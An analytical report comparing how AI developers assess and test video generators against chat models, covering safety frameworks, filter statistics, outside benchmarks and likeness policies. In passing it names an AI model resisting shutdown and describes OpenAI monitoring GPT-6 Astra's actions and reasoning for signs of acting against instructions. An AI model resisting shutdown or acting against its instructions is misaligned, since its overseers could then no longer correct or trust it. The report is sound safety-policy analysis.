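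The Sora 2 card is consistent with this explanation. It lists political persuasion, alongside violence and self-harm, among the content categories that OpenAI tested its filters against. When OpenAI announced the change, it said it would handle persuasion outside the framework by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse.

But OpenAI didn't explain why Sora 2's card has no framework section. Removing persuasion from the framework made the omission easier to justify, though other evidence suggests it wasn't the whole cause. OpenAI had already released an image generator without new framework tests in March 2025, three weeks before the removal. In 2026, with persuasion still absent from the framework, it included framework sections in its cards for two more image models. It could have included one in Sora 2's card, with a single sentence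 saying that the remaining categories were beyond the model's scope.

### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI gave two reasons for removing persuasion. It said that many of the challenges required solutions "at a systemic or societal level", such as standards and laws for marking AI-generated content. It also said that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria, but did not specify which ones.

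The problem was more likely severity than measurability, because OpenAI had measured GPT-4o's persuasiveness in 2024. Thousands of deaths are hard to trace to one persuasive model, because each listener still decides what to do. Speed may also have mattered, since a society can correct a false belief over time, though not always before an election or a riot.

The decision drew criticism. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher, as saying that OpenAI appeared to be "shifting its approach". Mowshowitz agreed that society has to respond to persuasive AI, but argued that this doesn't relieve OpenAI of responsibility. OpenAI could also have taken the less drastic step of moving persuasion to the "research categories", which the 2025 framework introduced for dangers that don't yet meet its criteria but need more study. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons there.

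Google, by contrast, added a category for harmful manipulation to its safety framework on September 22, 2025, eight days before OpenAI released Sora 2. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) says the category covers persuasive models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind told Axios that it had developed new evaluations for this, including some with human participants.

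On the most natural reading, Google DeepMind's threshold applies to a persuasive chat model but not to a video generator, however convincing its clips are. Google DeepMind defines the threshold as the ability to change beliefs and behaviour substantially "over the course of interactions with the model". A person who watches a fake speech on a social network never interacts with the model that made it. The person who wrote the prompt does, but already knows that the speech is fake.

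This wording fits the experimental evidence that conversation changes opinions more than ordinary video does. But it omits video's advantage, which was in convincing people that an event took place. OpenAI's old threshold suited video better in principle, because it referred to content rather than conversation. Google DeepMind calls its threshold exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

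### Gemini Omni

Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini Omni Flash, published in May 2026, doesn't include an assessment under the company's safety framework. It covers content safety and links to the framework report for Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model that answers in text. Google DeepMind may have relied on that report because it considered Omni part of the same family, with no relevant new abilities, but the card doesn't include this explanation.

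That reasoning would be sound for knowledge. If Gemini 3 Pro doesn't know enough to help someone build a weapon, a video model based on the same knowledge probably doesn't either. The reasoning is weaker for abilities that Gemini 3 Pro lacks. Omni can change what people say in an existing video, and a report on a model that only writes text can't show how dangerous that is. Google DeepMind evidently saw a risk, since it restricted the feature at launch, but it treated that risk as a content safety issue.

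OpenAI argued that scientific knowledge was beyond the scope of Sora as a video tool. That argument is also weaker for Omni, which Google DeepMind describes as combining "Gemini's intelligence" with its media models.

### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it confirmed that the model was its first to cross the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. The company had announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could no longer rule out that level in a forthcoming model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the release says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

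The rating led OpenAI to isolate the model more strictly, encrypt saved copies of it, monitor its actions and written reasoning, and require it to pass alignment tests before employees could use it. Whenever external users ran Astra with tools, OpenAI also monitored it for signs that it was acting against instructions. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that it had since held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and that frontier models should have no live internet access during training.

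These measures are designed for a system that can act. Most of them would serve little purpose for a model that only returns a video clip, because the clip can't attack a server or copy itself to another computer. In this respect the frameworks reflect a real difference between Astra and Sora.

However, Astra's rating depends on its having tools, which makes it an agent in the sense used here, so the comparison isn't strictly between chat and video. Without tools, Astra can still give a person expert help, but it can't carry out an attack itself. The rating applies to the model because anyone with suitable access can connect it to tools, whereas connecting a conventional video generator to tools would achieve very little.

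Astra is also an extreme case. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it rated the model low risk in every category except persuasion. A Sora card published then would have looked much like GPT-4o's on weapons and cyberattack. The wide gap between the ratings of video models and language models has opened since, mainly because language models have become more capable.

### Image models and readable text

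Image generators fall between video and chat models. They produce pictures, as video models do, but they now write well enough that a picture can contain a full page of instructions.

OpenAI wrote in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) that the image generator built into GPT-4o could render text and instructional diagrams, and that without safety controls it could "provide schematics and instructions for making weapons". Yet OpenAI said in a footnote that the launch did not trigger any framework evaluations beyond those it had originally run on GPT-4o.

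There is a good argument for this decision on weapons. The image generator was part of GPT-4o and drew on the same knowledge. GPT-4o had scored low on weapons risk in text, so its images should have had little dangerous knowledge to convey. In 2024, OpenAI had similarly found that GPT-4o's voice didn't meaningfully increase the risks the framework covered.

The argument doesn't work for persuasion, which was still a tracked category in March 2025. OpenAI's published persuasion tests of GPT-4o covered text and voice. OpenAI had run persuasion tests when it added voice to the model, but did not report any when it added photorealistic images. A photorealistic picture of a politician in handcuffs might affect people in a way that neither the text nor the voice tests could detect.

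OpenAI took the biological risk more seriously for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. It wrote prompts meant to produce pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances like biotoxins. A bioweapons expert examined the results. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the expert found that a limited number were accurate enough to potentially help a novice.

OpenAI responded by treating the model as if it had reached the High threshold in biology. It adapted its biological safety policy to images and applied it to all of the model's inputs and outputs. It also built a set of 772 images to test the monitor that enforces the policy. OpenAI had earlier treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). The image generator and the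 web-browsing agent therefore received the same precautionary rating in biology, despite their different outputs.

On cyberattack and AI self-improvement, OpenAI still relied on modality, arguing that image models can't create and run code in a way that would allow large-scale attacks or improve AI. But Images 2.0 has a "thinking" mode that adds reasoning, web search and other tool use. In that mode, a picture can include information that the image model never learned, because another part of the system looked it up. OpenAI's argument about running code may still hold, but assessing only what the image model learned in training is no longer enough.

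For ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September, OpenAI dropped the modality argument for cyberattack and kept it only for self-improvement. It adapted its language-model tests for biological and cyber risks to the image model. Both versions of the model scored below High in both areas, but OpenAI kept the biological precautions.

The lower result doesn't show that Images 2.5 is less dangerous than Images 2.0. An expert judged whether pictures from Images 2.0 could help a novice, while graders marked Images 2.5's answers to test questions. A model could fail many questions and still produce one useful infographic. Images 2.5 also had to fit both its reasoning and its answer into a picture, which may have lowered its score.

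### Could a video model reach a biological threshold?

Judging by the image models, the danger depends on whether a model has dangerous knowledge and can convey it accurately, be it in a paragraph, a diagram or a clip. Accuracy matters much more for weapons than for deception, because one wrong quantity can ruin a laboratory procedure, while viewers may not notice a misspelt sign in the background of a fake protest.

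Current video models are still limited in how well they render text. Google DeepMind lists perfectly accurate text among the limitations of Gemini Omni Flash. If a model also generates sound, however, a character in the clip can read the instructions aloud instead. OpenAI checked transcripts of Sora 2's audio as well as its pictures, which could catch spoken instructions if the filters looked for them.

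Video might teach some things better than text. OpenAI includes skill-building and help with laboratory work in its biological category, and people often learn manual techniques by watching others. A video model that could demonstrate a technique correctly might help a novice without any on-screen text. But a model that has learned what laboratories look like may produce a convincing but wrong demonstration. The published cards for Sora, Veo 3 and Omni describe no test that would settle this, although Google's finding of "limited" weapons capability in Veo 3 may reflect something similar.

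The case for clearing video models on biological risk is good for now, but it would be much weaker for a model that had a leading language model's knowledge and could write clearly on screen.

### Does "below every threshold" mean "less hazardous"?

A model that stays below every threshold is less hazardous in the ways the thresholds describe, but not necessarily less hazardous overall.

The framework also doesn't rank a chat model and a video model against each other if both are below the High threshold. OpenAI's first framework had low and medium levels that could have helped distinguish them, but OpenAI removed those levels in 2025 because they played no practical part in its decisions.

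The bar for severe harm is also very high, at hundreds of billions of dollars under OpenAI's definition. European losses to online financial scams of all kinds are estimated at about €4 billion a year, a rate at which they would take 25 years to reach €100 billion. A video model could cause a large share of these losses without approaching the bar.

Sexual deepfakes are a harder case, because the definition also includes the "grave injury of thousands of people". The sexualised images that Grok posted probably showed thousands of people. If grave injury includes lasting psychological injury, an episode like this might qualify as severe. The other criteria would not clearly exclude it:

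- The path to harm is plain, since people have already followed it.
- Researchers can measure whether a model makes such images.
- Editing tools existed in 2021, but not at this scale and cost.
- The people depicted suffer the harm at once, and nobody can retrieve every copy.

OpenAI evidently doesn't read its definition this way. It may mean physical injury, or count only harm from a single catastrophic event. The low framework ratings of video models therefore depend on how OpenAI defines injury as well as on what the models can do.

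The frameworks could still rank models correctly overall if catastrophes make up most of the expected harm. A 1% yearly chance of a $200 billion cyberattack equals an average loss of $2 billion a year, which is less than the estimate for European scams. A 5% chance equals $10 billion a year, which is more. Neither percentage comes from data, and nobody knows the true probability. A framework rating can show that a model could contribute to such an attack, but not how likely the attack is.

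### Veo 3 and the better deepfake tools

Google's remark that dedicated tools made better deepfakes than Veo 3 is a marginal-risk argument, which holds that Veo 3 adds little risk if abusers already have something better. The argument is convincing for a determined abuser who has already installed an openly released model without filters, because blocking him from Veo 3 would probably change nothing.

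This argument is less convincing for people who would never have installed a dedicated deepfake tool. Suppose S people switch from a dedicated tool to Veo 3, and N people start making harmful deepfakes only because Veo 3 is easy to use. If each person causes harm d with the dedicated tool and v with Veo 3, the change in total harm is N · v − S · (d − v).

Google's finding suggests that v is smaller than d, so people who switch do less harm than before, but it doesn't measure N, the number of newcomers. As an invented example, if 1,000 people switch and there are 500 newcomers, with d = 1 and v = 0.8, the newcomers add 400 units of harm and switching removes 200. Total harm rises by 200, even though each new deepfake does less harm than the old ones. The Grok episode is a real example of how much ease of use can matter.

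Google's comparison also covers only deepfakes. A dedicated deepfake tool usually puts one person's face or voice into existing footage, whereas Veo 3 can generate an entire scene with sound from a written prompt. Someone who wants fake footage of an explosion may not find a better tool than Veo 3.

The result also depends on the baseline. Google DeepMind defines its misuse thresholds relative to a world without generative AI. By that standard, Veo 3's deepfakes would add a good deal of risk, since most dedicated deepfake tools are themselves generative AI. But when it decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do, reasoning that a release probably adds little risk if similar models are available with few safeguards. By this second standard, Veo 3's deepfakes seem to add much less risk.

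A baseline that changes with the tools on the market creates a problem when many companies use it. Each can release a model slightly worse than the best existing tool and correctly say that it adds little risk, but together they can still make deepfakes cheap and common.

Under its own rules, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model at a High or Critical level without comparable ones, but only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. OpenAI must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These rules apply only to the tracked categories, so they don't cover deepfakes.

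### The case for narrow frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind can reply that they never intended their frameworks to cover every harm. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safeguards deal with many lesser harms. Google DeepMind describes its framework as a complement to its other safety practices. Google DeepMind (2025) also said it had sharpened the framework's definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance.

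This division of work is reasonable because assessing whether a model can help make a pathogen takes different skills from judging whether a clip is sexual. A committee that had to weigh bioweapons against nudity and graphic violence at every release might also spend too little time on the rare but catastrophic cases. OpenAI put substantial safeguards on Sora 2 without a framework rating, including blocking videos of real people who hadn't consented and not allowing users to upload videos at launch.

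The division leaves weaker commitments on the harms of video. OpenAI has promised to withhold any model that crosses a framework threshold until the safeguards are adequate. It hasn't published an equivalent rule for video models, such as a number of sexual deepfakes above which it would not release one.

Content policies are also easier to relax. OpenAI tried to prevent its earlier DALL·E image models from depicting any public figures. With GPT-4o's image generator, it allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out, citing the value of satire and education. OpenAI had good reasons for the change, but it didn't have to satisfy conditions like those in its marginal-risk rule first.

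The contrast is one of degree, because the frameworks are mostly voluntary and developers can rewrite them. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework again as its models approached or crossed the existing thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

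## Can safety test scores for video and chat be compared?

Nobody can rank video against chat from the safety scores published so far. The tests use different prompts, count different things as failures and divide by different totals, so a model that scores 1% and another that scores 4% may have equally good safeguards. The scores are more useful for comparing two versions of one system on the same prompts.

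In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues found no safety tests for video output, so there were no video scores to compare with those for chat. Three quarters of the evaluations they collected tested text, and only four tested audio. They did not think this distribution matched where harm was likely to occur. Researchers may have focused on text models because those spread first.

Researchers have since closed much of that gap by publishing several sets of tests for video generators. For one of the newest, from August 2026, Jiang and colleagues had experts label 32,592 generated outputs. Researchers have made less progress in comparing models across kinds of output. Miao and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues tested only video generators. *VMDT* tests both video generators and models that watch a video and answer in text, but it uses separate prompts for each.

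### How testers build a score

A content-safety test has four parts: a set of harmful requests, a unit to judge, a grader and a metric.

The choice of prompts can affect a safety score as much as the model does, because harder prompts will produce more failures from the same model. Of the 4,400 prompts that Miao and colleagues used, 2,325 came from real users of video generators, 1,230 from GPT-4, and 845 from published attack methods. OpenAI's prompts for Sora 2 came from red teaming.

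Chat tests usually score one reply at a time, which a grader can read in full. Video tests usually score a clip, but automated graders often see only part of it. Miao and colleagues thought one frame per second was enough because clips in 2024 changed slowly. For *VMDT*, GPT-4o saw ten frames from each clip of under ten seconds. The test's hazards included rapid flashing, which can trigger epileptic seizures. If the grader had only those ten frames, it could hardly have judged how fast a clip flashed.

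The grader also needs to know what the user wanted. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, judged each output twice, once alone and once alongside the request. An instruction to open a panel and disconnect the red wire looks harmless alone, but it is dangerous if the user's picture shows high-voltage equipment. A graphic image of wounds can break a rule even if the request was innocent. A test that judged outputs only on their own would probably make chat models look safer than they are, because a lot of harmful text looks ordinary until the grader knows its purpose.

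Video seems hard to grade automatically. Jiang and colleagues tried three automated graders, which were unanimous on only 62.29% of outputs. The graders missed harm conveyed by sound and picture together and harmful text in the frames, so the published results rely on a majority vote of three human experts. GPT-4o agreed with people on 86% of the clips checked for *VMDT*, while the automated grader that Peng and colleagues built for text and still images agreed with people 94% of the time. The two tests also differ in other ways, so the gap is only weak evidence that video is harder to grade.

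Grading errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests produce something harmful, a true rate of 2%. A grader that catches all 20 but wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 will report 69 failures, or 6.9%. A developer with good safeguards therefore needs a more accurate grader than one with poor ones.

### What OpenAI measured for Sora 2

OpenAI published two scores for each content category in Sora 2. The first, "not_unsafe", is the percentage of unsafe clips that the filters blocked. The second, "not_overrefuse", is the percentage of harmless clips that they let through. Subtracting each score from 100 gives the percentage of unsafe clips the filters missed and the percentage of harmless clips they wrongly blocked.

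| Category | Unsafe clips blocked | Unsafe clips missed | Harmless clips let through | Harmless clips blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no likeness | 96.04% | 3.96% | 96.20% | 3.80% |
| Sexual content with a likeness | 98.40% | 1.60% | 97.60% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 0.30% | 94.60% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 4.90% | 97.00% | 3.00% |
| Political persuasion | 95.52% | 4.48% | 98.67% | 1.33% |
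| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 3.18% | 99.11% | 0.89% |

For violence, the filters missed about one unsafe clip in 20 and blocked about one harmless clip in 33. Both figures are needed because a filter that blocked everything would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. The self-harm filter missed unsafe clips least often and blocked harmless ones most often, which suggests that OpenAI set it more strictly than the others, and it may not be a better filter.

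The share of unsafe clips missed differs from the pass rate, which is the share of harmful requests that still yield a harmful output after all safeguards. The clips came from OpenAI's helpful-only model, and in the released product a check on the prompt could have stopped some of the requests earlier. If such checks had stopped half the requests and the output filters had worked equally well on the rest, the pass rate for violence would have been 2.45% instead of 4.90%. The published figure is therefore closer to an upper limit for these prompts.

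Even a filter with a low rate of false blocks can block mostly harmless clips in ordinary use if few clips are unsafe. If 5,000 of a million clips were unsafe, filters with the error rates for violence would block 4,755 unsafe clips and 29,850 harmless ones, so 86% of the blocked clips would be harmless. The real proportion was probably lower, since OpenAI measured false blocks with prompts from red teaming, where even the harmless clips are likely to be borderline. But the example shows why a company might loosen a filter that appears accurate.

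### The same errors with different denominators

The raw counts in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) show how much a safety score depends on its denominator. In standard mode, OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules. The grader found that 685 of the images broke the rules, and the safeguards missed 27 of those. The missed images are 3.9% of the violations but 0.9% of all the images.

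In "thinking" mode, the safeguards missed 58 of 464 violations, or 12.5%, which amounts to 0.8% of the 6,944 images. Thinking mode is three times worse by the first measure and slightly better by the second. OpenAI explains that in this mode the model often turns a harmful request into a harmless picture, so fewer violations reach the filters. The violations that remain seem harder to catch. The 12.5% figure is more useful for judging the filters, and the 0.8% figure for estimating how often harmful requests succeed.

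For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI reported results as percentages of all prompts. It tested two new models, Sunburst and Flare, and the older Images 2.0 on the same prompts. The last column below, calculated from OpenAI's percentages, is closer to the measure it used for Sora 2.

| Model | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Unsafe images shown, as a share of blocked and unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
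| Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 4.7% |
| Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% | 6.8% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% | 6.6% |

With a similar denominator, Sunburst's figure is 4.7% and Sora 2's figure for violence is 4.90%. Comparing that 4.90% with Sunburst's 1.09%, which has a different denominator, could make the image model seem more than four times safer. Even the 4.7% and 4.90% aren't exactly comparable, because Sunburst's figure covers all categories and Sora 2's covers only violence. The blocked column for images also includes requests that OpenAI stopped before the model generated an image. Some of those might have produced a harmless picture, and leaving them out would raise Sunburst's 4.7%.

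The baseline also changed between the two cards. Images 2.0 showed an unsafe image for 0.9% of attempts in April and 1.64% in September. The rate nearly doubled for the same model, so something else in the test must have changed, such as the prompts, the grading or the safeguards. If OpenAI had published only the new model's 1.09% in September, a reader comparing it with April's 0.9% might have thought safety had got worse.

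OpenAI avoided that mistake by comparing the models on identical prompts with a McNemar test, which ignores every prompt on which both models succeed or both fail. If the models are equally safe, each remaining prompt is equally likely to be one that only the old model failed or one that only the new model failed. Suppose the old model alone failed on 8 prompts and the new model alone failed on 2. That would not be convincing evidence that the new model is safer, because a split at least that uneven occurs by chance about 11% of the time. None of the differences in unsafe images shown, overall or in any category, passed OpenAI's 5% threshold for significance. If a company can't establish such a difference between two of its own models on the same prompts, a small difference between a video model and a chat model on different prompts is very weak evidence that one is safer.

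### Scores for a chat model

The same testers have published both text and image results for GPT-5, a chat model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and has since replaced. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used 6,802 harmful scenarios to test 15 systems that handle both text and images. The table shows how often three automated judges rated output from GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 as harmful.

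| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text reply to text | 6.2% | 36.4% |
| Text reply to an image | 5.5% | 26.5% |
| Text reply in a test of multimodal understanding | 12.7% | 36.0% |
| Image from text | 26.4% | 44.0% |
| Edited image | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Image combined from several others | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| Image edited over several turns | 31.3% | 53.9% |

In tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5 failed on average about 8% of the time when it answered in text and 30% when it produced an image. (The paper's discussion puts the text figure below 5%, which contradicts its own results.) The gap may not mean that safeguards on images are weaker, because the tests started from 781 harmful targets for images and a separate 1,226 for text, in different categories, and the image targets may have been harder to guard against. For Gemini, the text and the images also came from two different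 models.

The image tasks can be better compared with each other, because Lee and colleagues kept the unwanted picture the same and changed only how the user asked for it. GPT-5 failed more often when combining images than when working from a written description. Not every system did worse with images than with text. An open model called Nexus-GEN failed about 43% of the time in text and 33% in images, perhaps because it was poor at following complicated editing instructions.

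These scores don't show that Sora 2 is safer than GPT-5, even though GPT-5's 6.2% is higher than any share of unsafe clips missed in Sora 2's table. Lee and colleagues chose their own prompts and judged the whole system's output, while OpenAI used its own prompts and measured only its filters. Results can vary greatly depending on who runs the test. OpenAI reported between 1% and 2% for its 2026 image models, while Lee and colleagues got 26.4% when they asked GPT-5 for images. Some of that difference may reflect progress between models, but the prompts and graders also differed.

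### Sampling error, and two swapped figures

Small samples also make scores uncertain. For the first Sora, OpenAI reported that its safeguards stopped 97.59% of violating samples for nudity and suggestive content, with about 200 samples per category. If p is the share stopped and n is the number of samples, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is about 2.1 percentage points, so the share stopped could be from 95.5% to 99.7%, and the share that got through from 0.3% to 4.5%.

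The real sample may have been a little larger. Checks on the input alone stopped 97.25%, which is 0.34 points less than the whole system stopped, but one sample in a set of 200 would make a difference of 0.5 points. Both percentages would fit a set of 291 samples in which the input checks missed eight and the whole system missed seven. The margin of error would then be 1.8 points, and checking the finished clips would have caught only one more sample.

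The first Sora's score was 97.59% and Sora 2's was 96.04%, a difference within the first figure's margin of error. The first test also covered the whole system, while the second covered only the filters on clips from a helpful-only model, so the lower score doesn't show that the filters had deteriorated.

Comparisons are even less reliable in categories with few prompts. OpenAI reported that Images 2.0 showed an unsafe image for 2.56% of extremism prompts and that both new models showed none. All the extremism percentages are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, in which 2.56% would be a single image. Even a model with no failures on 39 prompts could have a true failure rate as high as about 7%.

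The first Sora card also seems to contain a mistake in the results for the classifier OpenAI used to detect people under 18 in uploaded pictures. The classifier was meant to flag realistic children, but not adults or fictitious children such as cartoon characters. For adults, OpenAI's counts don't match its accuracies.

| Pictures | Number | Classified correctly | Published accuracy | Accuracy from the counts |
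|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.86% | 97.86% |
| Realistic adults | 1,370 | 1,334 | 99.28% | 97.37% |
| Fictitious adults | 965 | 958 | 97.37% | 99.27% |
| Fictitious children | 1,050 | 727 | 69.24% | 69.24% |

OpenAI appears to have swapped the accuracies in the two adult rows. If the counts are right, the classifier mistook 2.6% of real adults for children, rather than 0.7%. This doesn't affect the more important result, that it missed 34 of the 1,589 realistic children, or 2.1%.

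The overall precision of 80.95% means that about a fifth of the pictures the classifier flagged did not show a realistic child. Most of these errors were pictures of fictitious children. Without the fictitious pictures, the same classifier would have a precision of 97.7%.

### What outside testers found

In 2024, Miao and colleagues tested four video generators and had 60 volunteers check the results. On average across 12 categories, the share of clips that volunteers judged unsafe ranged from 40.9% for Gen2 to 59.0% for Pika. These models are now mainly of historical interest, but their scores for temporal risk still matter for interpreting newer tests. In that category, volunteers judged 90.6% of Pika's clips unsafe, compared with fewer than 5% for each of the other models. Miao and colleagues attributed the gap to Pika's greater ability.

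*VMDT* separates refusals from harmful results more clearly. The researchers gave seven generators 780 harmful prompts in 13 categories.

| Generator | Requests not refused | Harmful clips |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Reel | 37% | 10% |
| Luma | 75% | 17% |
| VideoCrafter2 | 100% | 24% |
| OpenSora 1.2 | 100% | 33% |
| Vchitect-2.0 | 100% | 33% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 100% | 36% |
| Pika | 97% | 40% |

VideoCrafter2 refused no requests but produced fewer harmful clips than Pika, which refused a few. Here too, the lower number may reflect a limited ability to follow prompts rather than greater safety.

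Ma and colleagues measured quality alongside safety for this reason. Of the five generators they tested, Runway's Gen-3 Turbo had the lowest average unsafety score (17.1) but also the lowest quality. CogVideoX had the highest unsafety score (44.5) and the highest quality. These scores are average ratings from GPT-4o, not percentages of clips that were harmful, so they can't be compared directly with those from *VMDT*. Although the paper appeared in 2026, it tested older models such as Kling 1.0.

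Jiang and colleagues used a stricter definition. Their experts counted an output as harmful only if it contained the intended kind of harm and conveyed the essential meaning of the request. Under this rule, a clip that is violent in an unintended way may not count as a failure, though a viewer might find it just as upsetting.

A much smaller test compared video generators by refusals alone. Between August 11 and October 6, 2025, ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, gave four generators the same 50 prompts, which covered Holocaust denial, conspiracy theories, extremist symbols and references to mass shooters. ADL's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs* reports that Sora 2 refused 30 prompts, Veo 3 refused ten, Hedra's Character-3 refused two, and the first Sora refused none.

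With 50 prompts, the margin of error on Sora 2's 60% score is about 14 points, but its lead over Veo 3 is too large to be chance. ADL had shared prompts with OpenAI after testing the first Sora earlier in the year, and Sora 2 refused several of them, so some of the lead may come from preparation. The result is good evidence that OpenAI had fixed known failures, but weaker evidence of how Sora 2 would handle new prompts.

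The ADL's and OpenAI's results can both be right, although they seem to conflict: Sora 2 made a video for 40% of the ADL's prompts, while OpenAI's filters missed only 3.18% of extremist and hateful clips. The ADL counted every request that a generator didn't refuse, even if the video only partly matched it. Many of the prompts also contained references that only someone familiar with extremist groups would recognise. In one case, all four generators produced a cartoon child wearing a shirt that praised a violent online network. If neither OpenAI's filter nor its grader recognised the network's name, the grader would have classed such a clip as harmless, and the score would not have included the filter's mistake.

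### From a pass rate to an amount of harm

Even with perfect pass rates for both video and chat, a developer would need to know how many harmful requests people make. The numbers in the following example are invented.

| | Video | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10 million | 2 billion |
| Harmful requests | 0.5%, or 50,000 | 0.1%, or 2 million |
| Pass rate | 4% | 1% |
| Harmful outputs | 2,000 | 20,000 |
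| Harmful outputs per million requests | 200 | 10 |

A video request is 20 times as likely as a chat request to produce harmful output, but chat produces 10 times as many harmful outputs in total. Video therefore causes more harm overall only if the average harmful clip does more than 10 times as much damage as the average harmful reply.

Safety tests measure only the pass rate, which differs by a factor of 4 here. The share of requests that are harmful differs by a factor of 5, and the number of requests by a factor of 200. If better video filters halved the pass rate, they would save 1,000 people from a harmful clip, assuming one victim per clip, but this would affect the comparison less than a change in how many people use either product.

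Sampling error makes the result uncertain. If testers had estimated the 4% from 200 samples, the true rate could plausibly lie between 2% and 8%. Depending on the true rate, a clip would have to be between 5 and 20 times as severe as a reply before video did more harm overall.

Averages can also hide rare disasters. Suppose each harmful clip does 1 unit of damage and each harmful reply does 0.05 units. Video then does 2,000 units of damage in total, and chat does 1,000. A single reply that did another 1,000 units would make the totals equal, and a pass rate based on a few hundred prompts would not reveal that risk.

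### What a fair test would hold constant

The best starting point is Lee and colleagues' approach of choosing the harmful result first and then writing requests for each kind of output. To compare video and chat, testers could choose aims that both can serve, such as promoting a fake investment or spreading hatred of a minority. For each aim, they would write one request for a clip and one for text, stating the purpose equally openly in both.

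The testers would have to compare the two at the same level, either as bare models or as complete systems, and allow equal effort on each. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once 34% of the time if each attempt had a 4% chance of success, and 10% of the time if each had a 1% chance. A video usually takes longer to generate than a chat reply, so the same number of attempts would usually take longer with the video model.

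The same human experts should review the videos and chat responses in full, knowing what the user wanted, and rate the severity of each on a common scale. Harmful outputs should be counted as a share of all harmful requests. Testers should also report how many outputs were harmless because the model failed to carry out the request rather than refusing it, since the next version may succeed.

A fair comparison also requires both systems to block harmless content at the same rate. Sora 2's filters blocked between 0.89% and 5.40% of harmless clips, depending on the category. If a chat system blocked 1% of harmless requests and a video system blocked 5%, the video system could have the lower pass rate merely because it was stricter. Testers with access to the filters could adjust both to block, for example, 2% of harmless requests before comparing pass rates.

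Such a test would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 4% and 1%, testers would need about 420 requests for each modality. To distinguish 2% from 1%, they would need about 2,300, plus another set that size for each category of harm they wanted to compare separately.

The comparison could not include some harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, because they have no counterpart in the other kind of output. Weidinger and colleagues also describe three layers of evaluation: what a system can produce, how people respond to the output, and how it affects society. A content test covers only the first, so testers can count how many fake investment videos get through without learning how many people would believe them.

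## When is one model vetted more strictly than another, and is the reason sound?

Developers restrict video models mainly by limiting whose face or voice can appear in a clip, and they restrict their most capable language models mainly by limiting who can use the models' dangerous capabilities. Developers have good reasons for both practices, but neither shows that one kind of model needs stricter vetting overall. OpenAI came closest to ranking kinds of output when it launched Sora 2, but it compared video with still images, not with chat.

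### What developers kept from video users

Microsoft took the most cautious course in April 2024, when its researchers described VASA-1 but didn't release it. The model could turn one photograph and a speech recording into a video of the person talking. The researchers said they had no plans to offer a demo, product or API until they were certain that people would use the technology responsibly, a condition that hardly any general-purpose tool could meet.

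OpenAI released Sora in stages instead. It announced the model in February 2024 and opened it to the public in December. In between, more than 300 early users in over 60 countries made at least 500,000 requests, which OpenAI used to adjust the safeguards. At release, users had to be at least 18, and only some could upload pictures or videos of people. OpenAI called such uploads "a vector of potential misuse", but artists valued the feature, so the company wanted to watch a small group use it first. OpenAI also refused to animate any picture that seemed to show a real child.

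When OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025, it loosened the age limit to let teenagers use the new app, with stricter filters than adults, but it tightened the rules on likeness. Access was initially by invitation, and OpenAI restricted all video uploads and any uploaded picture of a photorealistic person. Users couldn't generate public figures from a written prompt. Other real people could appear only if they had opted in through a feature first called "cameo" and later "characters". Those who opted in could choose who used their likeness, withdraw permission at any time, and see every video made with it, including other users' drafts. OpenAI justified these limits by citing the risk of deception and misuse of likeness from "hyperrealistic video and audio".

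The opt-in rule is well designed because the person who would suffer from a bad clip decides whether anyone can make it. By March 2026, however, OpenAI also let users make videos from photographs of family and friends after attesting that those people had agreed. This is much weaker consent, because a man who wants to humiliate a former partner can claim that she agreed. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos than to those made with characters, and always added a watermark when users shared them. The app closed in April, so there was little time to find out whether these measures were enough.

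OpenAI first said that it had tightened its policies relative to image generation in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025). It didn't list the changes, but one was to its rules on public figures. GPT-4o's image generator could depict adult public figures unless they opted out, while Sora 2 blocked depictions of them unless they opted in. OpenAI's reasons for tightening its policies (greater realism, motion and audio) support this change, since a video can make a politician appear to speak a promise, which a still picture can't. OpenAI didn't mention chat, and its reasons don't explain why video should face stricter rules than chat.

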